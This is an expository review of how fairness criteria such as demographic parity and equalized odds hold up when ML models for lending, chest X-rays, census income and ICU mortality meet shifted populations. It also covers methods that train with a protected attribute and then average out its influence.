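A lender receives new applications long before it learns who repays, so it would like to detect a shift from the applications alone. Concept shift can make this impossible, because applications can look the same even when repayment changes. Suppose half of group B's applicants still have high incomes, but higher rents have cut the repayment rate among these high-income applicants from 80% to 50%. The model still accepts 50% of the group, so demographic parity holds. However, its true positive rate in group B has fallen to 71%, its false positive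 rate has risen to 38% and its precision has dropped to 50%.

Even when the applications do change, they may not show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose 38 of 100 new applicants in group B have high incomes, down from 50. There are at least two explanations:

| | Base-rate shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| High-income applicants | 38 | 38 |
| Applicants who will repay | 30 | About 43 |
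| True positive rate | 80% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 13% |
| Does equalized odds still hold? | Yes | No |

The lender sees only the first row, which is the same in both columns. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer needs labels from the new population to test the conditions for equalized odds and equal opportunity. The condition for demographic parity involves no labels, so a developer can test it with unlabeled data.

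In this example, the first loans to come due would help the lender distinguish the two shifts, even without labels for everyone. Of the people it approves, 63% will repay under the base-rate shift and 80% under the covariate shift. Until those loans come due, the lender has to rely on what it knows about the cause, such as whether people in group B have lost income or face new costs.

### How large the gap can become

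A lender that knows roughly how much its applicants might change can calculate how bad the consequences could be. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive upper bounds on the gap in acceptance rates. If the base rate of group $g$ changes by at most $d_g$, and repayers and defaulters look the same as before, then for two groups

$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g d_g \, |\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g|$$

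In the first example, group B's base rate fell by 0.2 and group A's stayed the same, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which equals the gap that appeared. If group A's base rate could also change by 0.2, the bound would double to 0.24. The gap would reach 0.24 only if the two base rates moved in opposite directions, and there would be no gap if both fell by 0.2. Chen and colleagues note that the bound overestimates the gap when the groups move together, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the changes.

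The bound also shows that accuracy has a drawback. When a model separates repayers from defaulters better, TPR minus FPR is larger, so its acceptance rate changes more with the base rate.

For covariate shift, let $w_g(x)$ be the frequency of features $x$ in group $g$ after the shift divided by their frequency before it, and let $\beta_g$ be the group's old acceptance rate. Then

$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g (1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}(w_g)}$$

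When high incomes in group B fell from 50% to 20% of applicants, $w$ was 0.4 for high incomes and 1.6 for low ones, which gives a variance of 0.36. The bound is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.36} = 0.3$, and the acceptance rate did fall by 30 percentage points. The bound is exact here because income is the only feature and fully determines the decision. With many features, much of the variation in $w$ will be unrelated to who gets approved, so the bound will be too high.

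Chen and colleagues evaluated both bounds on about 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and sex was the protected attribute. A statistical test suggested that differences between states were closer to covariate shift, while changes within a state over time were closer to base-rate shift, so they used the corresponding bound for each. For models trained on 2014 data and applied to the same state in 2018, the bound was higher than the actual change in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the bound was useful only at some approval thresholds.

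Neither assumption held exactly in these data, so the results are encouraging but do not show that the bounds would hold elsewhere. When both kinds of shift occur, a lender can't add the two bounds without knowing what the population looked like after one shift and before the other.

### Methods that prepare for a shift

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a model fair, or to find out whether it will stay fair. All of the methods below need labeled training data that include the protected attribute.

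| Method | Change it covers | What else the developer needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Covariate shift | Features and group membership of the new applicants | The best result against the worst labels the method allows, with no firm limit on the true gap |
| High-confidence test | New proportions of one demographic attribute | The new proportions, or a range for each | A small, chosen probability of approving an unfair model |
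| Post-processing | Base-rate shift | Features and group membership of the new applicants | Demographic parity, apart from an estimation error that shrinks with more data |
| Worst-case audit | Limited changes in features, with base rates and group sizes fixed | A limit on how far the features can move | With high probability, a reported gap at least as large as the true one |
| Stability training | New sizes of the protected groups | A range of possible sizes | An approval rate close to a chosen level throughout that range |

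Reweighting the training records is also the usual response to covariate shift, but a few records with very large weights can dominate the result. Rezaei and colleagues instead use robust training, which they set up as a game between a predictor and an adversary. The predictor chooses a probability of repayment for each new applicant. The adversary chooses hypothetical true repayment probabilities for those applicants to maximize the predictor's combined penalty for error and unfairness.

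The adversary's probabilities must meet two constraints. On the training population, they must reproduce statistics of the real labels, such as how repayment varies with income. On the new applicants, they must match an estimate of how many people in each group would repay. Apart from the adjustment for fairness, the resulting predictions move toward 50% for kinds of applicants who were much rarer in the training data than they are now, because the model has little evidence about them.

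Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, applying three strengths of artificial covariate shift to each. It had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 cases, and in four of those it also matched or beat the best competing method on prediction error. The method depends on a good estimate of how common each kind of applicant is in the old and new populations. On one dataset, errors in that estimate noticeably affected the results when the shift was mild. The tests were also designed to satisfy the covariate-shift assumption, and a lender could not check that assumption from unlabeled applications.

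**High-confidence tests.** Giguere and colleagues developed Shifty, an algorithm that returns a model only if it passes a test for the population it will serve. Shifty splits the labeled data in two, trains a candidate model on one part and tests it on the other. The test reweights people to match the new proportions. In the example with race and sex, women rise from 50% to 80% of applicants, so each woman counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each man 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. This reweighting raises the candidate's racial gap in approval rates from zero to 6 percentage points.

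Shifty then calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap. It returns the model if the limit is within the developer's tolerance, and otherwise it returns "no solution found." A developer who knows only that women will be between 40% and 80% of applicants can enter that range, and the test uses the least favorable proportion in it. The developer also sets the acceptable probability of a mistake, which was 5% in the experiments. The version tested there uses Student's t-test, so its guarantee is only approximate unless the data are normally distributed.

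In one experiment, models predicted income from census records. Race was the protected attribute, and the proportion of women changed after training. Shifty returned unfair models less than 5% of the time after the shift. Similar algorithms that assume an unchanged population met the fairness limit on the training population but often violated it after the shift. Shifty needed somewhat more data to find a solution, and under some strict constraints it frequently found none. Each experiment had only 25 trials, so the failure rates are rough. The guarantee also fails if anything besides the proportions changes, for instance if the women who apply next year have different incomes from those who applied before.

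**Post-processing with unlabeled data.** Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for lenders that are committed to demographic parity and expect base rates to change. The method first estimates the new base rates without labels. In the first example, the lender knows from its old records that TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2, and it sees the model accept 38% of group B's new applicants. The lender can solve 0.38 = 0.2 + 0.6$p$ to get a base rate $p$ of 0.3.

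The method then updates the scores. The odds of repayment in group B have fallen from 1 to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, so it multiplies the odds of each person in that group by 0.43. A predicted 70% chance of repayment becomes 50%. Finally, it sets a threshold for each group so that the acceptance rates match, choosing the common rate with the lowest estimated error.

In a simulation where the two groups' base rates of 30% and 50% swapped, this reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, and accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%. On census data resampled to create a moderate shift, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In the simulation, about 500 unlabeled examples per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05.

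Most of that improvement came from the new thresholds. Equalizing acceptance rates with the old, uncorrected scores left a gap of 0.023, which is almost as small. The correction is more useful for estimating the model's error rate before labels arrive, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the type of shift. If group B's applicants had lost income instead, the true base rate would be 43%, but the method would still estimate 30%. Parity would hold, because the lender can observe acceptance rates directly, but the error estimate would be wrong. In the simulation, restoring parity also raised the violation of equalized odds (the sum of the gaps in TPR and FPR) from 0.029 to about 0.15.

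**Worst-case audits.** An auditor may not know what kind of shift to expect. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) calculate the largest unfairness a model could show in any population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. The distance here limits how far people's features can move.

In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most a distance $\delta$. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 people in each group. If 6 of the people it rejects in group A are within $\delta$ of approval, and 5 of those it approves in group B are within $\delta$ of rejection, the approvals could become 56 and 45, a gap of 11 percentage points. The auditor also calculates the gap when group A loses approvals and group B gains them, and reports the larger of the two. Another version limits the average distance moved instead. The algorithm then moves the people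 who add most to the gap per unit of distance, until it reaches the limit.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the worst case calculated from a sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from. To cover other populations within a distance $\delta$, the auditor has to widen the limit by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They tested the method on home equity loan data by repeating the same procedure 10,000 times: draw 1,000 records, train a model and compare the worst case with the gap in the full dataset. The worst case was usually larger. This is good evidence that the method protects against unlucky samples, but the test did not involve a changed population.

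The method also treats labels and group membership as fixed, so it excludes populations whose base rates or group sizes differ from those in the data. An audit for demographic parity would therefore miss the fall in group B's base rate that opened a 12-point gap in the first example. Choosing $\delta$ is also difficult, because it is hard to say how far a recession would move people's features.

**Stability training.** Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness itself as resistance to change. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the acceptance rates in the two groups and $s$ the share of applicants who belong to group B. The overall acceptance rate is

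$$r_A + s\,(r_B - r_A)$$

Suppose a model accepts groups A and B at fixed rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, and group B makes up a share $s$ of the applicants. The model's overall acceptance rate is the same for every value of $s$ exactly when $r_A = r_B$, which is demographic parity. If the model accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, its overall rate falls in a straight line from 60% to 40% as group B grows from none of the applicants to all of them. The size of the line's slope is the parity gap. Similarly, the overall true positive rate is the same for every group B share of the repayers exactly when equal opportunity holds, and otherwise the size of the slope is the equal opportunity gap.

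A model that satisfies parity exactly is therefore already stable in this sense. Taturyan and colleagues propose a training method that also keeps the overall rate close to a target, such as the average prediction of an unconstrained model. The method trains 30 models, each with different weights on the two groups. It then looks for the mixture of their predictions that has the lowest estimated loss while keeping the overall rate near the target as $s$ varies. The developer needs no data from the new population, but must assume that people within each group stay the same.

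Taturyan and colleagues trained models on census data from California and applied them to 11 other states with different proportions of White residents. Their method stayed closest to its target in all 11, though its acceptance rate varied somewhat from state to state because the states differ in more than their racial composition. Overall, its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods. But on a standard income dataset with demographic parity as the goal, it lost more accuracy than the other methods did to reach low levels of unfairness.

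## Tests of fair models in new hospitals, states and years

Premise (c) is that the people a model is used on resemble the people in its training data. Researchers test it by training a model in one place, applying it unchanged in another, and comparing its decisions with the labels recorded there. Most of the direct tests date from 2021 to 2024, and studies from 2026 help to explain their results.

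### Chest X-rays from six sources

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used six public collections of chest X-rays, two from Maryland and one each from Boston, Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. They trained 3,456 neural networks on the Boston collection, each to detect one of four things: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality. They trained three networks, each from a different random starting point, for every combination of these four tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods and 12 settings per method.

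For each attribute, the researchers compared how often each network missed illness in two groups, such as patients over 80 and patients under 40. A network that misses illness at the same rate in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, if detecting illness is treated as the favorable prediction.

Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the age groups. For enlarged hearts the gap was about 20 points, and two debiasing methods could close it in Boston with little loss of accuracy. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. DANN adds an adversary that predicts the patient's group from the network's internal features, and trains the network to make those predictions fail. The fairer networks did worse on other measures. When the task was to recognize normal X-rays, networks with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger differences in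 calibration between groups, as the theorem by Kleinberg and coauthors would suggest.

Accuracy carried over well to the other collections. In all 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be most accurate elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For each combination, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation, across networks, between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for lung fluid and age, so a developer could have picked out the fairest networks from Boston data alone. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs and race and sex combined, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical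 AI on outside data.

A new gap can open because a model deteriorates more for one group than for another. One network, trained on the Stanford collection to recognize normal X-rays, missed illness there at rates that differed by 0.1 percentage points between women and men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points. The gap at any new site is the old gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes, and debiasing at the training site addresses only the old gap.

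### Decision thresholds at a second hospital

The threshold at which a model calls an X-ray abnormal may be part of the difficulty. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two networks with thresholds tuned on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection from Maryland. The networks still ranked patients well elsewhere. One had an average ranking score (the chance of placing a random patient with the condition above one without it) of 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. But the share of cases the two networks detected changed a great deal.

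| Network and finding | Detected at NIH | Detected at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fluid in the lungs (edema) | 42.4% | 0.8% (Stanford) |
| DenseNet-121, enlarged heart | 40.9% | 13.6% (Stanford) |
| ViT-B/16, partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 49.5% | 70.0% (Stanford) |
| ViT-B/16, scarring (fibrosis) | 20.2% | 44.7% (Vietnam) |

These figures do not compare groups of patients, so they do not measure fairness, but fairness could fail for the same reason. Suppose a hospital sets a threshold for each group so that its model detects 80% of the ill patients in both. In group A, ill patients' scores are spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.90, and the threshold is 0.50. In group B, they are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.60, and the threshold is 0.40. At a second hospital, a different X-ray machine lowers every score by 0.1. The model still ranks the patients within each group in the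 same order, but with the same thresholds it detects 60% of the ill patients in group A and 40% in group B.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, examined 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold for all patients. They trained the models on data pooled from several hospitals, including the ones where they tested them, so this was not a test of unfamiliar hospitals. In Boston and at Stanford, none of the models had a statistically significant race difference in ranking score. The race difference in false positive rates, however, was significant in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median model, the race group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays than the group with the fewest in Boston, and 6 more at Stanford. The models and thresholds were the same at both hospitals. (Only the Boston data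 included Hispanic patients, and comparing an extra group tends to widen the range.)

Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the median model raised a false alarm on 13 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from white patients, but it detected 50% of findings in the Hispanic patients and 70% in the white patients. A single threshold is therefore stricter for some groups than for others. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether new thresholds would remove the differences.

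Their finding about ranking is less certain. The median race difference in ranking score in Boston was 0.060, but the test could typically detect only differences above about 0.082, so it may have missed real differences.

The study also found that 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in ranking when the two hospitals' test data were pooled, although none had one within either hospital. The hospitals had contributed different proportions of each race, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Yang and colleagues merged their five outside collections when they calculated the 16 correlations, so some of the age and sex gaps they measured may be differences between sites. Only the Stanford collection records race, so their race results avoid this problem but depend on a single outside hospital.

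### Networks that recognize who the patient is

A *shortcut* is a pattern that helps a model predict the label in its training data but has no direct connection to the illness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that all six models it tested were worse at recognizing collapsed lungs in X-rays without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models apparently relied on the drain as a sign of the condition, which is little help in diagnosing patients who haven't been treated yet. Age, race or sex can serve as a shortcut in the same way if an illness is more common in one group at the training hospital.

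To measure how much demographic information a network had encoded, Yang and colleagues froze the trained network and extracted the internal features it used for diagnosis. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model, to predict the patient's age, race or sex from those features. The proxy-strength scores of Ceccon and her coauthors instead measured what a separate classifier could learn from the original data. In Boston, networks that encoded more demographic information had larger fairness gaps. The paper gives correlations for five combinations, ranging from 0.59 to 0.82.

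Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a network to use elsewhere, in 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Each rule used only data from the training site, and they compared its choice with the network that turned out to be fairest at the new site. Choosing the network that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best. A likely reason is that debiasing can balance a network's errors in Boston while the network still relies on a link between age and illness that differs elsewhere.

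The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻⁹⁴ for these comparisons, which greatly overstates the certainty. A rank test on 42 cases cannot produce a value that small, so the p-values seem to come from treating 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations. The advantage is also an average, so the rule can still pick a poor network for a particular hospital.

Newer evidence suggests that the amount of information a model encodes about race is a poor measure of its unfairness. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, built classifiers on different layers of one large image model. Features from the early layers predicted race with scores of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. Yet the early layers produced some of the largest differences in performance between groups. As Tschantz's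 distinction between capacity and use implies, a classifier can contain information about race without relying on it. Gupta and colleagues used only Boston data and measured differences in ranking, so their results do not contradict Yang's on missed illness at new hospitals. But they mean that a hospital has to measure performance gaps between groups directly.

Removing demographic information has had modest results. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) distorted X-rays by rotating, stretching and shrinking them and adding a fisheye effect. Networks trained and tested on the distorted images were worse at recognizing race. When a network learned to detect illness from such images, the difference in its error rate between races fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the second figure was 0.7 to 9.7 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Removing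 demographic information can also discard useful medical knowledge, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer.

### From one state to fifty

Fairness can also fail to carry over in tabular data. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built datasets from an annual US Census Bureau survey, covering all 50 states and the years 2014 to 2018. For one task, they trained a model in one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, adjusted its thresholds to achieve demographic parity by race there, and applied it to the other 49 states. Both the parity gap and accuracy varied substantially from state to state.

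Time had much less effect. A model that satisfied parity on national data from 2014 still did so on each year's data through 2018, although its accuracy fell slightly. Parity depends on each group's features staying the same. The jobs and education of Black Americans as a whole change little in four years but can differ a good deal between two states. The comparison between years and states is not entirely even, because changes in different states can cancel out in national data. The period also contained no recession, so the results are little evidence of how a model would do in one.

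Correcting the model separately in each state gave more accurate predictions than a single national correction (80.2% against 79.2%). Both methods cut the national parity gap from about 17 percentage points to less than one.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, used the same census data to test a training method designed for unknown shifts. Instead of penalizing the dependence between predictions and group membership in the training data, Dr. FERMI penalizes the strongest dependence that could arise in slightly different data. In the simplest case, if $D$ is the dependence in the training data and $\epsilon$ is how much it might increase, the penalty changes from $D^2$ to

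$$(D+\epsilon)^2 = D^2 + 2\epsilon D + \epsilon^2$$

The middle term makes the penalty fall faster as $D$ shrinks, even when $D$ is already small. Cutting $D$ from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the ordinary penalty by only 0.0003, but it lowers the new one by 0.0023 when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

The researchers trained models in California with race and sex as protected attributes. They set every method to an equal opportunity gap of 0.02 there, then averaged the results over the 50 states.

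| Method | Average gap, 50 states | Accuracy in California | Average accuracy, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods | 0.051–0.135 | 71.4–73.8% | 68.4–70.2% |
| Dr. FERMI, three versions | 0.035–0.039 | 73.1–73.6% | 69.7–70.1% |
| Dr. FERMI with extra protection for accuracy, three versions | 0.043–0.047 | 73.8–74.2% | 70.3–70.9% |

The gap grew under every method, but by much less under Dr. FERMI, with little loss of accuracy. These results are averages over 50 states, so the gaps may still be large in some of them. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also prove that, for any shift, some setting of their method keeps the demographic parity gap as small as the developer likes. But the guarantee puts no limit on the loss of accuracy, and a model can satisfy parity anywhere by making the same prediction for everyone.

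Models trained in Utah, which had the largest initial gap, stayed fairer in other states than models trained in Virginia, which had the smallest. Perhaps a fairness constraint has little to correct in a state like Virginia, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the patterns that cause unfairness elsewhere.

### Several shifts at once in health records and skin photographs

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models at one hospital and tested them at another, using data from ten American hospitals. The models predicted which intensive-care patients would die in the hospital, without using race or any fairness constraint. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. The share of deaths that a model failed to predict typically differed between the two groups by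 5 to 17 percentage points, with a median of 9. Which group had the higher share varied.

When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and trained on larger samples, the models ranked patients almost as well in a new region as in the one they were trained on, but the median gap in missed deaths was still 4 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the models transferred well.

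Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found that a fairness constraint made their model less fair in a new setting. The model predicted whether a patient would spend more than three days in intensive care. They trained it on general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. Before they applied the constraint, accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 percentage points in both types of unit, but the pattern was different. Patients aged 45 to 64 got less accurate predictions than other groups in the general units and more accurate ones in the cardiac units.

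Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age reduced the accuracy gap in the general units to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, which did not have the pattern the adjustment corrected for, it widened the gap to 11.4 points and raised the violation of equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16.

Their other model identified skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points for patients in the United States, but by up to 12.86 points for patients in Colombia.

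To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph in which age and sex influence a person's skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. They then tested one link at a time:

1. They compared the patients' ages and found that the Colombian patients were older.
2. They weighted the patients so that the two countries had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories still differed significantly.
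3. They weighted the patients to match on condition as well, then compared a summary of the photographs, which also differed.

The population, the frequency of the conditions and the photographs had therefore all changed at once, which Schrouff and colleagues call a *compound shift*. The health records also had a compound shift, probably because the model did not have the reason for a patient's admission, which affects almost everything else in the record.

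Methods built for a single shift fail here because each relies on something staying the same. For example, the guarantee that Asiaee and Aryan proved for equalized odds holds only if ill and healthy people in each group look the same as before. Suppose a model detects 80% of the ill patients in a group and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones. At a new clinic, the share who are ill falls from 50% to 30%, and poorer photographs of this group reduce detection to 60%. The model flags 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of the group. A method that allows only for a new base rate $p$ assumes that the group's error rates are unchanged. It solves 0.32 = 0.2 + 0.6$p$ and gives an estimate that 20% of the group are ill. The true share is 30%, and the model misses 40% of those patients.

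Choosing only stable features, as in the simulated flu clinics, does not help with the intensive-care data either, because the compound shift left no suitable features. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some labeled data early from the places where the model will be used, so that developers can test what differs. A test on a small sample can still miss a shift.

### Biased labels and small groups at the new site

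All of these tests treat the labels at the new site as correct. The labels in the Boston and Stanford X-ray collections come from software that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists at both hospitals overlook a disease more often in the same group, a model that copies them can appear equally fair in both places. If only the radiologists at the second hospital overlook it more often in that group, a model that finds the disease will appear to make false positives. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* suggests that cleaner labels in the Vietnamese data may explain why its two networks ranked patients better there than at NIH, where they were trained.

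Small groups make the measured gaps unreliable. One of the ten hospitals in the intensive-care study had only 74 Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. If they died at a rate typical of the hospitals in the database, about three to seven of them died. Missing one more of those deaths would raise the share of deaths the model missed by 14 to 33 percentage points.

Chance also produces a difference between the best and worst groups, since that difference can never be negative. To measure this, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded races among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance. A test that treated every X-ray as independent still found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, because many patients had several X-rays. A test that resampled whole patients found one 5% of the time, the intended rate. But when the researchers added enough noise to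 the smallest group's scores to create a typical gap of 0.078 in ranking score, that second test detected a difference only 64% of the time.

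## Training with the protected attribute and then removing its influence

Tests in new hospitals and states compare a model's decisions with the labels recorded there, so they are little help to a lender that distrusts its labels. If the lender deletes race, the model still learns the racial penalty through proxies. A fairness constraint may lead the model to give those proxies even more weight. The lender can instead let the model use race during training and then remove race's influence from the predictions.

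### Two steps

The lender first trains an ordinary model, $\hat y(x, a)$, on all the features and the protected attribute, without any fairness constraint. For each new applicant, it then computes what the model would predict for every possible value of the attribute and averages the results:

$$\hat y_\pi(x) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,\hat y(x, a')$$

The weights $\pi(a')$ add up to 1 and are the same for everyone. The applicant's own race does not appear in the formula, so the lender doesn't need to ask for it.

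Training with race matters because the model then has no use for a substitute. In the loan example, the discriminating clerk charges $\beta_0 - x_1 + a$, where $x_1$ is salary and $a$ is +1 for non-white applicants and −1 for white ones. Neighborhood, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.8 with race. When the file includes race, least squares gives race a weight of 1 and neighborhood a weight of 0, because neighborhood explains nothing more about the clerk's rates. Averaging over the two values of race with equal weights gives

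$$\tfrac12(\beta_0 - x_1 + 1) + \tfrac12(\beta_0 - x_1 - 1) = \beta_0 - x_1$$

which is the fair clerk's formula. If the base rate is 8% and an applicant's salary lowers it by 1.5 points, the full model predicts 7.5% for a non-white applicant and 5.5% for a white one. Under the averaged model, everyone with that salary pays 6.5%.

The method also works in the mortgage version of the example, where flood risk justifies a weight of 0.3 on neighborhood. The table compares the method with the alternatives. Cross-loss is the error on fair data, here excluding the random variation in the clerks' rates.

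| Method | Weight on neighborhood | Weight on race | Cross-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with race and keep it | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete race | 1.1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Delete race and neighborhood | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Train with race, then average over it | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The lender gets the fair weight of 0.3 from the biased records without outside data on floods, but only because the clerk discriminated in a particularly simple way.

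### From population averages to optimal weights

An early version of the idea comes from economics. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered models that set prices or determine eligibility. Such models are often barred from using race, gender or age, but they can use zip codes and credit scores, which are contentious because they correlate with those attributes. Pope and Sydnor proposed a way to remove the proxy effects of these variables while losing less accuracy than a ban on them would.

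IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the procedure as a possible safeguard for governments that use statistical profiling. The analyst includes the contentious variable when estimating the model, then replaces it with its population average when making predictions. This reduces the model's predictive power, but also the risk of discrimination against minorities.

Averaging the attribute gives the same result as averaging the predictions in a linear model, but not in a logistic regression. Suppose an applicant's features contribute 1 to the log-odds of approval, and race adds or subtracts 2. Setting race to its average of 0 leaves log-odds of 1, which is a probability of 73%. Averaging the two predictions, 95% and 27%, gives 61%.

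In 2022, Grabowicz and colleagues proposed averaging the predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population. They call the result a *marginal interventional mixture*, "interventional" because the developer sets the attribute to each value in turn, whatever the applicant's real one is. They wanted to remove the attribute's influence while leaving the influence of the other features as it was in the full model. They prove that the mixture does this for the other features taken together, if influence means the average change in the prediction when those features change. They also built more complicated versions that preserve the influence of each feature separately, but in simulations these performed about the same.

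Their 2023 paper introduces the *optimal interventional mixture*. Here Grabowicz and colleagues keep the full model fixed and search for the weights that give the lowest loss on the training data:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi E[\ell(Y, \hat y_\pi(X))]$$

For the usual loss functions this problem is convex, so any minimum the search finds is a global minimum. The method extends easily to several protected attributes. With two races and two sexes, for example, it averages four predictions for each applicant.

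### What the guarantee assumes

Grabowicz and colleagues prove that the optimal mixture recovers fair decisions, apart from a constant, when discrimination takes an additive form. Let the fair and recorded decisions be

$$u = f(x) + v, \qquad y = f(x) + h(a) + v$$

where $h(a)$ is a penalty or bonus that depends only on the protected attribute, and $v$ is random noise unrelated to the features and the attribute. The model must be *correctly specified*, which means that it can represent $f(x) + h(a)$, and the training method must converge on the right answer as the data grow. The full model then approaches $f(x) + h(a)$. Averaging over the attribute with fixed weights turns $h$ into a constant, $C$, and leaves $f(x) + C$. The proof also covers models flexible enough to approximate any function, such as large neural networks.

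The constant is zero in the loan example because the clerk's penalty and bonus cancel out. Suppose instead that the clerk charged white applicants the fair rate and added two points for everyone else. The averaged model would charge everyone one point too much. Nobody could discover this from the records, because they would look the same if the fair rate were one point higher and the clerk had subtracted a point for white applicants and added one for everyone else. Grabowicz and colleagues call the constant practically irrelevant because it affects everyone equally. That is reasonable if the lender only ranks applicants, but an extra percentage point matters to borrowers and can change who qualifies under a fixed cut-off.

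The data must also make it possible to distinguish the effect of race from the effects of its proxies. If race and neighborhood have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimated weight on neighborhood is $1/(1 - 0.8^2) = 2.8$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about 50 times as large, so the lender needs about 50 times as many records for the same precision. If each neighborhood contained only one race, no amount of data would separate their effects.

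### When one group's credentials count half

Discrimination need not be a fixed penalty. Suppose a fair evaluator scores job applicants by adding their credentials, $q$, to their test result, $t$. The actual evaluators do this for group A, but they count group B's credentials at half their value. The groups are equally large and have similar credentials. A flexible model that knows each applicant's group learns both rules, and averaging them gives

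$$\tfrac12(q + t) + \tfrac12(0.5q + t) = 0.75q + t$$

The averaged rule is the same for everyone, but it isn't the fair rule. The fair rule gives a score of 12 to an applicant with credentials of 10 and a test result of 2, and 11.5 to an applicant with credentials of 6 and a test result of 5.5. The averaged rule gives them 9.5 and 10, so the wrong person gets the job, whichever groups they belong to. The size of the error also depends on the mix of past applicants. If group B had been a fifth of them, the weight on credentials would have been 0.9.

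A developer who knew that the evaluators had treated group A fairly could put all the weight on group A's rule and recover $q + t$. But the records would look the same if credentials should count only half as much and the evaluators had overrated group A's credentials.

Randomly flipped labels cause a similar problem. If evaluators give half of group B's qualified applicants the wrong label, someone with a true probability $p$ of being qualified has a recorded probability of $p$ in group A and $0.5p$ in group B. The average is $0.75p$. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the model approves a person whose true probability is 0.9, since their average is 0.675, but rejects a person at 0.6, whose average is 0.45. A threshold of 0.375 would fix this because the ranking is still correct, but the developer would have to know how many labels were wrong to choose it.

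### Experiments with known fair labels

The most informative experiments use data to which the researchers added the discrimination themselves, so they know the fair decisions. Grabowicz and colleagues' main simulation generated yes-or-no decisions that depended on one legitimate feature. They compared the optimal mixture with ordinary training and several fair-learning methods, first on fair data and then on data in which the protected attribute also influenced the decision. They varied the correlation between the feature and the attribute, averaging over 100 random datasets each time.

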